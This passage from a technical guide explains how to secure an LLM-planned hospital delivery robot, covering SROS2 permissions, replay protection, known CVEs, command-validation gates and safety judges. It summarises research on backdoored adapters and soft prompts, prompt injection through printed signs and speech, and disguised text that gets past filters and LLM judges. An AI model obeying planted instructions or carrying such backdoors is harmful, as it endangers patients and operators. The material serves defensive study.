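The developer then assigns each process to an enclave, a named identity with its own private key, certificate and permissions. Processes that share an enclave also share its permissions, so the planner and the gate need separate enclaves. They must also run as separate processes, because ROS 2 loads an enclave's files for the whole process rather than for each node inside it.

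Two signed files contain the rules. The governance file applies to the whole network. In the example from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it bars unauthenticated participants and requires encryption of the data on every topic. The permissions file applies to one enclave and lists which topics that enclave may publish to and which it may subscribe to. If anyone changes even a space in the permissions file, the signature no longer matches and, under strict enforcement, the node fails to start.

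When two nodes discover each other, they perform a handshake:

1. They exchange certificates, and each checks that the trusted authority signed the other's.
2. Each sends the other a challenge, and the other signs it to prove that it holds its private key.
3. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret without sending it over the network.
4. They derive session keys from the secret. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a code to each message that reveals any change.

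The middleware also checks each node's permissions against the topics it requests. ROS 2 Design's *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, so a node gets access only if a rule allows it.

Security in ROS 2 stays off until the developer sets an environment variable, even if all the security files are in place. Once it is on, a node that cannot find its files still starts, but without protection. Protected nodes do not communicate with it, so a developer will probably notice one misconfigured node. A wrong file path that affects every node is harder to notice, because the robot works normally without protection. According to the ROS 2 documentation, setting the security strategy to "Enforce" makes nodes that cannot find their files fail to launch.

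### A policy for the planner and the gate

On the hospital robot, the planner should be able to publish only plan proposals, and only the gate should be able to publish velocity commands. Navigation software computes new velocities many times a second, so it publishes them on a separate topic. The gate forwards them only while an approved drive is in progress.

| Enclave | May publish | May subscribe to |
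|---|---|---|
| Planner | Plan proposals | Scene descriptions, mission status |
| Navigation | Proposed velocities | Laser scans, position |
| Gate | Velocity commands, mission status | Plan proposals, proposed velocities |
| Controller | Wheel speeds | Velocity commands |

Each permissions file ends with a default of "DENY", as in the example from the ROS 2 documentation's *Setting access controls*, so the planner's file does not need to mention velocity commands. The same default has to cover driving goals, which Nav2 accepts through an action made up of several topics and services. Only the gate should have access to those topics and services, because otherwise the planner could start a drive without publishing a velocity.

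The velocity topic should have exactly one authorized publisher. Xia, Gao and Shi point out in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* that topics stay anonymous under SROS2, so a subscriber cannot identify which of several permitted nodes sent a message. If only the gate may publish on the topic, the controller does not need to identify the sender.

DDS Security protects a topic's messages with symmetric keys, so a subscriber holds the same key as the publisher. A compromised logging program with permission to read velocity commands might therefore forge one. The standard has a stronger setting that adds a separate authentication code for each receiver, but the governance file that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues print does not use it.

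SROS2 can also generate a policy automatically by monitoring a running robot and allowing all the activity it detects. This is a convenient first draft, but if the planner still controlled the wheels directly during that run, the policy will allow that control in all later runs.

Someone who steals the planner's enclave files can join as the planner from any machine that can reach the robot's network, read the scene descriptions and propose a delivery to Station 103. The controller will still reject the thief's velocity commands. But the proposal will carry the planner's valid signature, so the gate's signature check will not detect the theft. Only a comparison with the approved mission would stop the delivery.

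Other keys are more dangerous to lose. A thief with the gate's key can drive the wheels directly, and a thief with the certificate authority's private key can create new identities with any permissions.

### Old messages with valid signatures

A signature shows who created a message but not when. In a replay attack, which requires no key, an attacker might record the encrypted command "forward at half a meter per second" while the corridor is clear and send the same bytes again when a patient is standing there.

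Let *K* be the session key, *n* a sequence number, *t* the time of sending and *m* the command. The sender attaches a code *c* = MAC<sub>*K*</sub>(*n*, *t*, *m*), which only someone with *K* can compute. The receiver accepts the message if *c* is correct, *n* is greater than the last accepted number, and the message is no older than a limit Δ.

The sequence number, session key and time limit each stop a different attack. If the receiver has already accepted message 40, it can use the sequence number to reject a second copy. Counters may restart when the robot reboots, which could make yesterday's message 40 look new. But the handshake has produced a different session key since then, so the old message's authentication code fails. An attacker on the link can also intercept message 41 and deliver it late. Because that message arrives only once, in the right order and under the current key,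 the receiver can detect the delay only by checking the time limit.

The right value of Δ depends on the link. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1 meter per second has traveled at most 20 centimeters since the gate sent the command. Plan proposals can have a longer limit, but they need a second timestamp because planning takes seconds, and a proposal that just left the planner may be based on a much older camera image. Both limits depend on accurate clocks, and an attacker who can set the receiver's clock back can make a delayed message look recent.

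*Robot Operating System 2* (2022) states that DDS encryption prevents third parties from replaying data into the network. But the middleware cannot determine how old a velocity command may safely be, so the developer has to make the controller check each command's age. MAVLink uses one 48-bit timestamp as both a counter and a clock, counting steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015. On each link, the receiver rejects a signed message unless its timestamp is later than the previous message's timestamp.

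A planner can still request the same delivery twice by giving the second request a new number and time, so the signed mission must prevent duplicate deliveries.

### What the cryptography costs

*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from small wheeled robots with single-board computers. Navigation used 42.5 percent of the processor and an exploration task used 45.2 percent, and turning on SROS2 did not significantly increase either figure. The researchers' own additional encryption layer raised processor use to 62.9 and 72.3 percent and added about 4 milliseconds to each message, although they expect a version in C++ instead of Python to have less overhead.

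They consider 4 milliseconds negligible because cloud-connected robots already tolerate much longer network delays. That is reasonable for plan proposals, but in the humanoid controller of *ReactiveBFM*, the same security layer would take more than half of the spare time in each cycle, and a motor loop that runs a thousand times a second could not use it. On fast links, the developer should reserve slow public-key operations for the handshake and protect individual messages with symmetric keys, as SROS2 does. The fastest loops can run on a single board, so that their signals never cross a network.

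### Known weaknesses of SROS2

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws using a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a simplified system and reports those that break a rule. They assumed the attacker already controls one robot in a shared fleet and holds its valid credentials. They found four flaws in each of the three ROS 2 releases they examined.

| Flaw | What the attacker gains |
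|---|---|
| SROS2 does not revoke an old permissions file when the owner issues a new one | Rights that the owner has withdrawn |
| A running node keeps its old permissions until it restarts | The same rights, for as long as the node keeps running |
| The default settings sign the outer part of each message but do not encrypt it | Knowledge of which nodes communicate and on which topics |
| Official sample permissions files also contain other nodes' rules | Knowledge of the other nodes' access rights |

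In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot used the first flaw to keep its access to earlier work areas and closed automatic doors on other robots. In a simulated clinic, the third flaw revealed which robot was patrolling the nurses' rooms and which was making deliveries. In a test with three physical robots, one sent false positions in another's name. The control station then planned a wrong path for the victim, and the victim hit walls and other robots. When its own obstacle avoidance was turned on, the victim stopped instead.

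The first flaw would affect the hospital robot if an early version of the planner had been allowed to publish velocities. The old permissions file would still have a valid signature, and anyone who kept a copy could use it with the planner's key. The sample permissions file in the ROS 2 documentation is valid for ten years. A validity period of weeks would limit the damage.

Only some of these problems have a fix. Deng and colleagues say in their abstract that the latest SROS2 version includes their suggested mitigation, but the body of the paper describes only new instructions for revoking certificates by hand. According to Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features*, developers have been able to add a certificate revocation list to an enclave since the Humble release of 2022. The list blocks certificates but not permissions files. Because a permissions file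 applies to a name, the old file could remain usable if a replacement certificate has the same name, so the new identity should have a new one. Xia and colleagues, who tested Humble, write that withdrawing an enclave before it expires still requires updating the files on every device and restarting the nodes.

They also found that a node can start another node under a different enclave if it can obtain that enclave's files, and the new node does not inherit the first one's restrictions. A malicious package could use this to gain extra rights, and 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used packages from outside developers. The ROS 2 team acknowledged the report. Until the software prevents this, the planner should run under an operating system account that cannot read the gate's key. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar had already warned in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*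 (2019) that DDS Security assumes the operating system is secure and does not keep checking that it is.

NVD's *CVE-2023-24010 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a more direct failure in which some DDS products verified the signatures on permissions files incorrectly, so an attacker with a valid certificate could take full control of the protected network. On the hospital robot, a compromised planner might grant itself the right to publish velocity commands. Using one certificate authority for both identities and permissions, as the SROS2 tools do by default, makes such self-signed permissions possible, so a developer should create a separate authority for each. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) lists the Fast DDS packages for releases 25.10 and 26.04 as "Needs evaluation", meaning it is not yet determined whether they are vulnerable.

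Another flaw in Fast DDS made it accept permissions from an authority whose certificate had expired, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-24807* (2025). The entry rates the impact as low and lists corrected versions, including 2.6.10 and 3.2.0.

### One key for every robot

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth service that Unitree robots use for Wi-Fi setup. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. All of these robots contained the same built-in keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could authenticate to another within Bluetooth range. A second flaw in the same service let the attacker run commands with full administrator rights.

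The robots did use encryption, but a correctly encrypted message proves only that the sender knows a key shared across Unitree products. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, notes that the attack could spread by itself across a fleet, and contrasts Unitree's fleet-wide credentials with Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate keys for each device. With separate keys, an attacker who opens up one robot cannot use its keys on another.

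Unitree announced later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them in updates. Owners have to install the updates to benefit from them, and some robots in use may still run the old software.

The flaw would also have defeated a well-designed topic policy. An attacker with administrator rights on the robot's computer can read the gate's key from the disk, or stop the gate and replace it. Setup and maintenance interfaces therefore need authentication at least as strong as the command path's.

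### Remote bridges and tool servers

ROS 2 nodes usually find one another by sending announcements across the local network. These do not normally travel over the internet, so developers who want remote access often install a bridge. *ROS2 Connect* (Schott, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a server beside the robot and a client at the operator's end. The server exchanges no data until the client presents a valid token, and then forwards only the topics, services and actions that the owner has listed in advance.

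In tests between a home and a university, this bridge had lower delays than three alternatives. Zenoh, the closest, was about 1 millisecond slower for small messages and up to 16 milliseconds slower for large ones, so authentication and a list of permitted topics need not make a bridge slow. A deployment should add TLS, which the paper does not mention, because anyone who intercepts the token could reuse it.

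A bridge republishes remote messages under its own enclave, so nodes on the robot authenticate the bridge, not the person who sent the message. If an operator and a maintenance company share one bridge, each has all of the bridge's permissions. The hospital robot's bridge should be able to publish delivery requests but not velocities.

Bridges to older robots are riskier because ROS 1 has no built-in security. Xia and colleagues found that an attacker with one ROS 2 node could use the ROS 1 side of such a bridge to publish on ROS 2 topics that SROS2 was supposed to protect.

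Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers raise the same problem for language models. MCP is an open standard for giving a model functions it can call as tools, and an MCP server for a robot translates the model's tool calls into ROS messages. The 2025 versions of the standard made authorization optional, so the developer has to ensure that only the intended planner can connect. The planner should also verify the server, since a fake server could send it false sensor readings.

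Even with authentication on both sides, the server's own permissions determine what the planner can do. PolicyLayer, which offers a filter for such servers, rates a ROS tool that publishes on topics as high-risk. It recommends argument checks and rate limits, such as ten calls a minute. Rate limits offer only partial protection here, because one velocity command can start the robot moving. Running the MCP server inside the planner's enclave is safer, because DDS will block velocity commands there whatever the model outputs.

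### Signatures on model files

If the model runs on the robot, its files need authentication as well. An attacker who replaces the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, can change every later plan without altering any messages. The same applies to an adapter, a small set of additional weights that specializes a model for a task.

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing software works this way. At every start, the robot should recompute the hashes and verify the signature before loading the model, because someone may have changed the files since the download. The list should also name the approved combination of base model, adapter and standing instructions, since genuine files can be combined into a planner that nobody has tested.

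A valid signature shows that a file came from its publisher, but a signed adapter may still be poisoned if the publisher trained it on bad data or signed it without testing it. The hospital cannot inspect the weights of a cloud model. TLS confirms that the answer came from the provider, but not which version of the model produced it.

### Valid credentials on a harmful command

These checks do not stop the false notice on the corridor wall. The camera is genuine and signs its images. TLS carries the scene description to the right cloud model and brings the plan back unchanged. The planner signs the proposal for Station 103 with its own key and sends it on a permitted topic, with a new sequence number and the correct time. If the gate checks only the sender, it accepts the proposal, and the controller receives authenticated commands that take P1 to the wrong nurse.

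The same happens if a genuine sensor reports false data or if an attacker takes over the planner while it is running. Stronger encryption would not help, because the attacker is using the key exactly as the planner would, so the gate has to check the command itself.

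## Validating a command before it is dispatched

Suppose the planner proposes the drive to Nurse Station 101, and the gate has confirmed that the message is authentic. The proposal is in JSON, a text format that consists of named fields and their values:

```json
{
  "skill": "navigate",
  "location": "nurse_station_101",
  "max_speed_m_per_s": 0.8,
  "scene_time": "14:12:05"
}
```

The last field gives the time of the newest camera image in the planner's prompt. The program around the model should fill it in, because a time generated by the model would only be a guess. The gate reads the command before it is translated into map coordinates, so the station's name is still there to check.

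### Six checks on one command

| Check | A command it refuses | A command it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and types | The speed is "fast" instead of a number | A drive to Station 103 in the correct format |
| Units and ranges | The speed is 80, because the model worked in centimeters per second | 0.8 meters per second in a corridor crowded with patients |
| Known names | Station 110, which is not on the map | Station 103, which is |
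| Agreement with the request | Station 103, when the nurse asked for Station 101 | Station 101, when the nurse misspoke and meant Station 110 |
| Preconditions | A drive while the medicine compartment is unlocked | A drive with a broken latch that its sensor reports as locked |
| Expiry | A command based on a five-minute-old image | A drive into a trolley that rolled into the corridor two seconds ago |

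The order matters because most checks need the result of an earlier one. The gate cannot compare a speed with a limit until it has checked that the speed is a number, and it cannot compare a destination with the request until it has matched the name to a place. The last two checks depend on the time and the robot's state, which keep changing, so the gate should run them immediately before dispatch and repeat them if the command has waited in a queue.

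A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields a command may contain and the type of each. It should also reject any field it does not list. For example, the command above leaves out Nav2's behavior tree field, so the gate can reject any value the planner supplies for it and attach the developer-approved tree instead.

Range checks catch many unit mistakes, but not all. A turn of 1.57 is a quarter turn in radians and a tiny movement in degrees, and either could be a valid command. Putting the unit in the field's name makes the mistake less likely. The way the developer writes the range check also determines whether it catches NaN ("not a number"), a special value that some JSON parsers accept. Checking whether NaN is greater or less than any number always returns false, so a gate that rejects speeds above 1 would let NaN through, while a gate that accepts only speeds from 0 to 1 would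 reject it.

The gate looks up names in a record of places and objects that the model cannot edit. *ADM-Planner* (2026), a planning system for robot arms on mobile bases, follows a similar rule when preparing the model's input, copying object identifiers and positions from its memory rather than inferring them from text in the scene. A notice on the wall therefore cannot create a new delivery point, although it can still mention an existing one.

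The fourth check includes the rule that Liu and colleagues use against substituted destinations. To apply this rule, the gate needs its own copy of the request, with the package and the destination in separate fields, and a record of where that copy came from. If the gate relied on the planner's summary instead, the notice could change both the summary and the command, and the two would still match.

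Preconditions apply to the rest of the plan as well as to the next step. If the pickup at the pharmacy fails, the remaining steps should not stay in the queue, or the robot will drive to Station 101 with an empty compartment. *ADM-Planner* keeps the remaining steps only while their preconditions hold. When a step fails, the planner discards the remaining steps and has the model plan again from the robot's current state.

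To check whether a command has expired, the gate subtracts the scene time from its own clock. The age limit has to allow time for planning, so it cannot be strict enough to exclude the trolley, which only the obstacle sensors can handle.

### Why a parser should reject instead of guessing

A parser turns the command's text into separate values. Language models sometimes surround JSON with an explanation, leave out a comma or omit a field. Developers are tempted to have the parser repair such output, and a repaired command can make the robot move in a way that nobody authorized.

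A parser that dispatches the first text resembling a command in the model's reply can dispatch one that the planner was only quoting. For example, the planner might correctly report that a notice on the wall contains an instruction to drive to Station 103, quote it, and then give its own command for Station 101. The parser would send the robot to Station 103. A parser that replaces a missing location with the previous destination would send the robot back to the pharmacy. A parser that matches unknown names to the closest known name could change Station 110 to Station 101, even when the planner had copied the request correctly.

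If a command contains the location field twice, with the values 101 and 103, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The gate could therefore check 101 while the next program reads 103. To prevent this, the gate should reject any command with duplicate fields. It should also build a new message from the values it has checked instead of forwarding the original text.

The gate can return a rejected command to the planner with an error message. Each retry has to go through all the checks again, and the gate should limit the number of retries, because a planner with unlimited retries may eventually produce a wrong command that passes. Developers can reduce format errors with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing text that would break the schema, but a correctly formatted command can still have the wrong destination.

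### Valid commands from a poisoned model

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested whether an attacker can exploit this gap by tampering with the model. Their attacker has no access to the robot, its middleware or its network, but publishes an adapter containing a backdoor, which a developer unknowingly installs. The model behaves normally until an instruction contains a particular trigger phrase, and then it produces the attacker's command.

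The test system had three ROS 2 nodes. The first received the user's instruction, and the second ran the language model, which replied in JSON with a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. The third converted these values into a velocity command and published it, and nothing checked the model's output before it reached the wheels.

The researchers poisoned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in two ways, each time with about 500 clean training examples and 300 poisoned ones. In the first version, the poisoned examples taught the model to write the wrong instruction in words, such as "turn left" when the user had said "forward". The system then prompted the model again for the JSON command. The trigger changed the wording, but the JSON usually still matched the user's request, and the robot moved correctly.

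In the second version, the poisoned examples contained the malicious JSON itself. The robot turned left against the user's instruction in an average of 83 percent of triggered trials. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were right more than 93 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent before poisoning. The response again took less than a second, excluding the DeepSeek model, whose response times varied too much to include. The researchers ran the tests in a simple simulator and on a small wheeled robot.

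Poisoned reasoning can still cause harm. The first attack probably failed because the model still had the user's instruction when it wrote the JSON, so it could correct the command at that step. A system that mechanically converted the words "turn left" into a command would have carried out the attack.

The malicious commands pass every syntax check because they are correctly formed. The robot has to be able to turn left, so the schema permits it, and the speeds are within range. A syntax check only determines whether a command is one the robot accepts, so a poisoned model can pass it by outputting an accepted command that is wrong for the situation. On the hospital robot, the equivalent would be a correctly formatted command to drive to Station 103.

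Xie and Wei-Kocsis then added a second language model, Llama-3-8B, as a verifier. It received the user's instruction and the proposed JSON, and the system blocked the command if the verifier found a mismatch. The attack success rate fell to about 20 percent, and the robot followed clean instructions about as well as before. But the time from instruction to movement rose from under 1 second to 8–9 seconds. That delay may be acceptable once per delivery, but it is too long for checking individual velocity commands.

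The verifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had previously worked. For this robot, a conventional program could probably have done better. The training examples use four movements: forward, backward, left and right. If the user selected one of them on a screen, a program could compare the selection with the signs of the two speeds almost instantly, and the trigger would not affect the result. A language model is useful as a verifier when the request exists only as free text.

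### Rules that cover a whole plan

The six checks examine one command at a time, but some dangers depend on the order of the steps. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order and time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The requirement that the robot confirm the label on P1 before it leaves for Station 101 looks like this:

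¬drive_to_101 U label_confirmed

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the rule reads "no drive to Station 101 until the label is confirmed". A program goes through the plan step by step and tracks whether the robot has confirmed the label. A plan to pick up P1, drive to Station 101, scan the label and hand P1 over fails at the second step. If the scan comes before the drive, the plan passes. The program always gives the same answer for the same plan, and checking a rule this simple takes almost no computing power.

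A rule such as "Do not enter private offices" is useful only if the program can identify which rooms are private offices. In RoboGuard, a safety system published in 2025, the designer first provides general rules and a description of the robot. During operation, a language model reads the robot's record of its surroundings and turns the rules into temporal-logic formulas about specific rooms and objects. A conventional algorithm then compares the plan with the formulas and changes the plan where it breaks them, keeping as much of it as it safely can.

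In its developers' tests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans executed under jailbreak attacks from 92 percent to less than 2.5 percent, and it withstood adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the safeguard and tries to get around it. The design helps because the model that writes the formulas receives the rules and the robot's record of its surroundings, but not the request that misled the planner. An attacker who can change that record has a better chance of success. For example, if a false door sign makes the robot record a private office as a storeroom, the formula for private offices will not cover that room.

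Repairing a plan is also riskier than rejecting it. A plan with one step removed may satisfy every formula and still not do what the nurse asked. If the repair deleted the stop at the pharmacy, for instance, the robot would arrive at Station 101 without the medicine. The gate should therefore compare the repaired plan with the request again.

### Safety contracts and missing information

Even a correct rule cannot help if the command leaves out the information the rule needs. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to bring "the bottle from the fridge" to a person in the bedroom. The request breaks no rule, but the robot does not know what is in the bottle. The paper's system, SafeGate, can ask for the missing information.

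SafeGate first uses a language model to look for hazards in the command. The model considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level it checks for physical injury, psychological harm, limits of the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences that remain after the task ends. The model also lists missing information. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template that specifies how to prevent it.

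A deterministic program makes the decision by applying these rules in order and stopping at the first that fits:

1. Reject the command if it has a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
2. Ask the user if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Defer the command if a hazard has no template, until someone writes one.
4. Ask the user if critical information is missing.
5. Ask the user if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
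6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

For an authorized command, SafeGate combines the matching templates into a task safety contract. The contract contains invariants that must hold in every state, guards that must hold before a particular kind of action, and abort conditions that must never occur. For the medicine delivery, an invariant might be that the compartment stays locked while the robot drives. A guard might require the robot to be at Station 101 before it hands over P1, and an abort condition might be a person within half a meter of the moving arm.

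The planner generates a plan from a prompt that includes the contract, and SafeGate simulates the plan symbolically. Starting from the current state *s*<sub>0</sub>, it works out the state *s*<sub>*i*</sub> that each action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> should produce, including where objects are, which doors are open and how far away people are. The plan passes if every invariant holds in every state, every guard for *a*<sub>*i*</sub> holds in the preceding state *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, and no state meets an abort condition. SafeGate rejects the command if the planner cannot fix a failing plan within a set number of attempts.

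During execution, a monitor checks the same contract before and after each action and halts the robot if a condition fails. The planner cannot override the halt. But a drive down a long corridor counts as one action, so a patient could step out and move away again between two checks. These checks therefore do not replace continuous monitoring at a lower level.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four alternatives on 230 commands. One alternative, SELP, checks a plan against constraints it derives from the command's text.

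| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Can ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | Yes |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | Yes |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | No |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | No |

In 30 further scenarios in a household simulator, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard let 28 through. The 28 included all ten tasks with missing information and all ten in which the danger appeared only after the robot had finished.

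RoboGuard's 39 percent is consistent with the figure of less than 2.5 percent from its developers, who tested it on jailbreaks. This benchmark includes many commands whose danger none of RoboGuard's rules described. The comparison favors SafeGate, because its developers compiled the test commands and wrote its first hazard templates. But it still shows how much a rule-based system's coverage depends on who wrote the rules and which dangers they considered.

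SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask for clarification. It deferred only 28.3 percent of them, compared with 91.3 percent for GPT-4o. The zero in the table covers only commands labeled unsafe, so it does not show what happened when SafeGate went ahead with an ambiguous one.

The sixth rule is another weakness because it authorizes a command when the model has reported no serious problem, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. If misleading text causes the model to omit a hazard, the deterministic program receives an empty list and approves the command. The program's decision is predictable, but it depends on the language model's judgment. A designer could reduce this risk by requiring a match with an approved type of task before the sixth rule applies.

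### Language models as judges of plans

Writing rules for every danger is slow, so some researchers use a language model to judge the finished plan. One team has worked on both this kind of judge and an attack that it might stop.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts a backdoor in a soft prompt, a short list of trained numbers that adapts a shared language model to one robot's work. The attacker either supplies the training data or carries out the training. The shared model is unchanged, so checking the signature on its files would not reveal the backdoor. When a trigger appeared in the task description, planners based on seven models produced 97 to 100 percent of the harmful steps the attacker had chosen.

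Ordinary testing would be unlikely to uncover the backdoor. Without a trigger, the poisoned planners almost never produced the harmful steps, and in simulation they completed household tasks about as often as clean planners did. Filtering out a known trigger would not be enough, because one soft prompt could contain 20 triggers, the weakest of which worked 98.1 percent of the time. The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, which used a toy knife on a toy hand. The models were open and fairly small, and all the tasks were household tasks, so the rates may differ for large commercial models or hospital robots.

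A deterministic check could have stopped that plan. If the schema allowed the "cut" skill only on food, the gate would have refused the last step. In other harmful plans, every step uses a permitted skill on a permitted object. For example, a robot might put a medicine container in a box and later throw the box away. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a judge meant for such cases.

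*PROTEA* first removes from the scene description any objects that the plan does not involve. A language model then judges the plan's actions one at a time. After each action it judges harmless, a second call to a language model updates the description with the result, for example that medicine is now in a box. If an action is judged malicious, the robot stops.

*PROTEA* tests the judge by inserting harmful behavior into ordinary household plans. According to the project page, the dataset contains 1,438 plans, both harmless and malicious. The easiest malicious plans have all the harmful steps in a row, while the hardest separate them with five or more harmless steps. The tests did not use plans from *MuTRAP*'s backdoored planners, so they do not show directly that the judge would stop that attack.

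When the judge used the simplest method, reading the whole plan at once, its recall (the share of malicious plans it caught) varied widely by model. Recall was 96 percent for Grok-3-mini and 94 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only 53 percent for Mixtral-8x22B and 51 percent for Phi-4. Precision, the share of flagged plans that were malicious, was at least 90 percent for all six models.

Judging step by step helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones raise more false alarms. Precision fell from 90 to 81 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 93 to 69 percent for Grok-3-mini, while recall hardly changed. The models flagged a robot for merely approaching a trash can or for throwing away clean towels. They were worst at recognizing the loss of important items such as keys and phones, a category that would include the medicine container.

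If the dataset includes all 750 harmless plans the researchers started from, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 9 percent of them when it judged whole plans and about 20 percent when it judged step by step. At those rates, a hospital robot with 100 legitimate deliveries a day would have about 9 to 20 of them blocked, and staff might soon get used to overriding the judge. The real rate could be lower because hospital deliveries are more repetitive than household tasks, but a hospital should measure it before relying on the judge.

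The step-by-step method is also slow. It needed about 22 to 26 model calls per plan, and the average time per plan ranged from 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini to 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. If the planner takes 3 seconds, the judge would account for most of the mission's preparation time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

### What a judge may read and decide

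The manipulation that works on the planner may also work on the judge. Altaweel and colleagues assume that their judge is trustworthy, but that assumption is weakest when both models read the same text. If the scene description includes the wording of the notice on the wall, an attacker can write the notice to deceive the judge as well, perhaps by adding that the pharmacy has approved the change.

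The designer can reduce this exposure by limiting what the judge receives. The judge in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's experiment received only the user's instruction and the proposed command, so text in the surroundings could not reach it directly. It also ran without the poisoned adapter. If it had shared that adapter with the planner, the trigger in the instruction could have affected both. But a judge that has no information about the surroundings cannot recognize that the beaker on the table contains acid. A reasonable compromise is to give it a structured list of objects from a separate perception program, provided the list leaves out free text from signs and labels.

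Limiting the judge's authority matters more. It should be able to refuse a command or send it to a person, but never to approve one that the deterministic checks have refused. An attacker who fools the judge then gains nothing beyond what the other checks already allow. An attacker can still make it refuse legitimate deliveries, which is a problem, though usually a less serious one than a harmful movement. If the judge doesn't answer in time, the gate should refuse the command.

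Some designs also add a safeguard after the judge. In SAFER, the system described in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, a second model reviews the planner's work for safety, and control barrier functions set mathematical limits on the robot's motion that still apply if the reviewer misses something.

Whether a judge is worth the delay depends on the task. *PROTEA*'s step-by-step judge would probably approve the delivery to Station 103, because it checks for harm and its prompt does not include the original task. A cleaning robot on the same ward handles bleach and other chemicals in unlisted containers, so it has more to gain from a judge that takes several seconds to check what the robot is about to mix.

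## Tying each action to an authorized mission

A printed notice says that Station 101 is closed and directs the robot to Station 103. The planner's proposal to go there is authentic and correctly formed, and the trip is safe because the corridor is clear, but nobody authorized it.

Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. By their definition, an attacker has hijacked a mission when the robot can carry out the plan and every action in it passes the safety check, but at least one action is outside Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *t*), the set of actions the mission permits. A gate with its own copy of the request can detect the change, as long as nothing the planner reads can alter that copy.

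### Instructions planted in the surroundings

Prompt injection is text or speech from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. To attack a robot this way, someone may need only a sheet of paper. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed the workspace of a robot arm tasked with sorting fruit and vegetables into colored baskets. They put one of 20 printed notes in each scene and asked three models what to pick up and where to put it. The models' plans matched the attacker's goal in 27.0 percent of trials for GPT-4o, 29.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. Fuller instructions from the operator did not help, and all three models were most vulnerable when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule. In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the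 note. The arm never moved, so these rates describe only plans.

A more determined attacker can optimize the sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used software to search for the wording and appearance that worked best across many images of a scene. It assumes the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can query the model beforehand. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 72.8 percent of cases when a model chose a drone's emergency landing site, 81.8 percent when it made driving decisions and 95.5 percent when it tracked objects from the air. The researchers also tested printed signs on a real robotic vehicle's route, where a second vehicle blocked the way. GPT-4o told the robotic vehicle to proceed about 4 percent of the time without a sign and 88 percent of the time with one on the second vehicle, even though one of its explanations acknowledged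 that moving forward could cause a collision.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tests instructions injected through written text and speech. Its simulated wheeled robot reads the text on an object and drives to one of two zones. Three kinds of injected text sent the robot to the wrong zone in an average of 83.5 percent of runs across five models. Model size did not predict resistance. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed every injection, while one with 8 billion always ignored the most explicit kind and always followed the other two. Injections in synthetic speech worked in 89 of 90 runs on the one model tested, although transcription had badly garbled some of the wording.

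The third channel was the range sensor, whose readings a program turned into a written description for the model's prompt. False readings produced the turn or stop the attacker wanted in all 90 runs. This attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, which SROS2 would prevent. Without SROS2, an attacker with that access could also command the wheels directly, but false readings are harder to notice afterwards because the robot appears in the logs to be responding sensibly to an obstacle. A mission check would not catch them either, since stopping and turning are normal parts of a delivery.

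Filtering the text stops many attacks, but it can miss disguised ones and block harmless text. Dorzhiev's filter combined fixed rules with a language model as judge, and it stopped every known attack. When he disguised the text in 19 ways, 58 of 570 attempts got through, all from two of the disguises. Each time, the fixed rules had classified the text as clean, so the judge never ran. One of the more effective rules blocked any text that named both zones. In a hospital, the same rule would block an ordinary sign that lists several nurse stations.

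### Compiling and signing the mission

In AuthGuard-R, the system that Chepuri and Srivastava propose, a program called the mission compiler turns the operator's request into a structured mission before the robot moves. The compiler may use a language model to suggest the fields, but the mission takes effect only after it passes a fixed schema check and the operator confirms it. If the nurse asks for "the package" to go to "the office", the compiler must resolve which package and which office before the operator confirms the mission.

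The signed fields for the delivery might look like this. The speed limit and the guard are illustrative.

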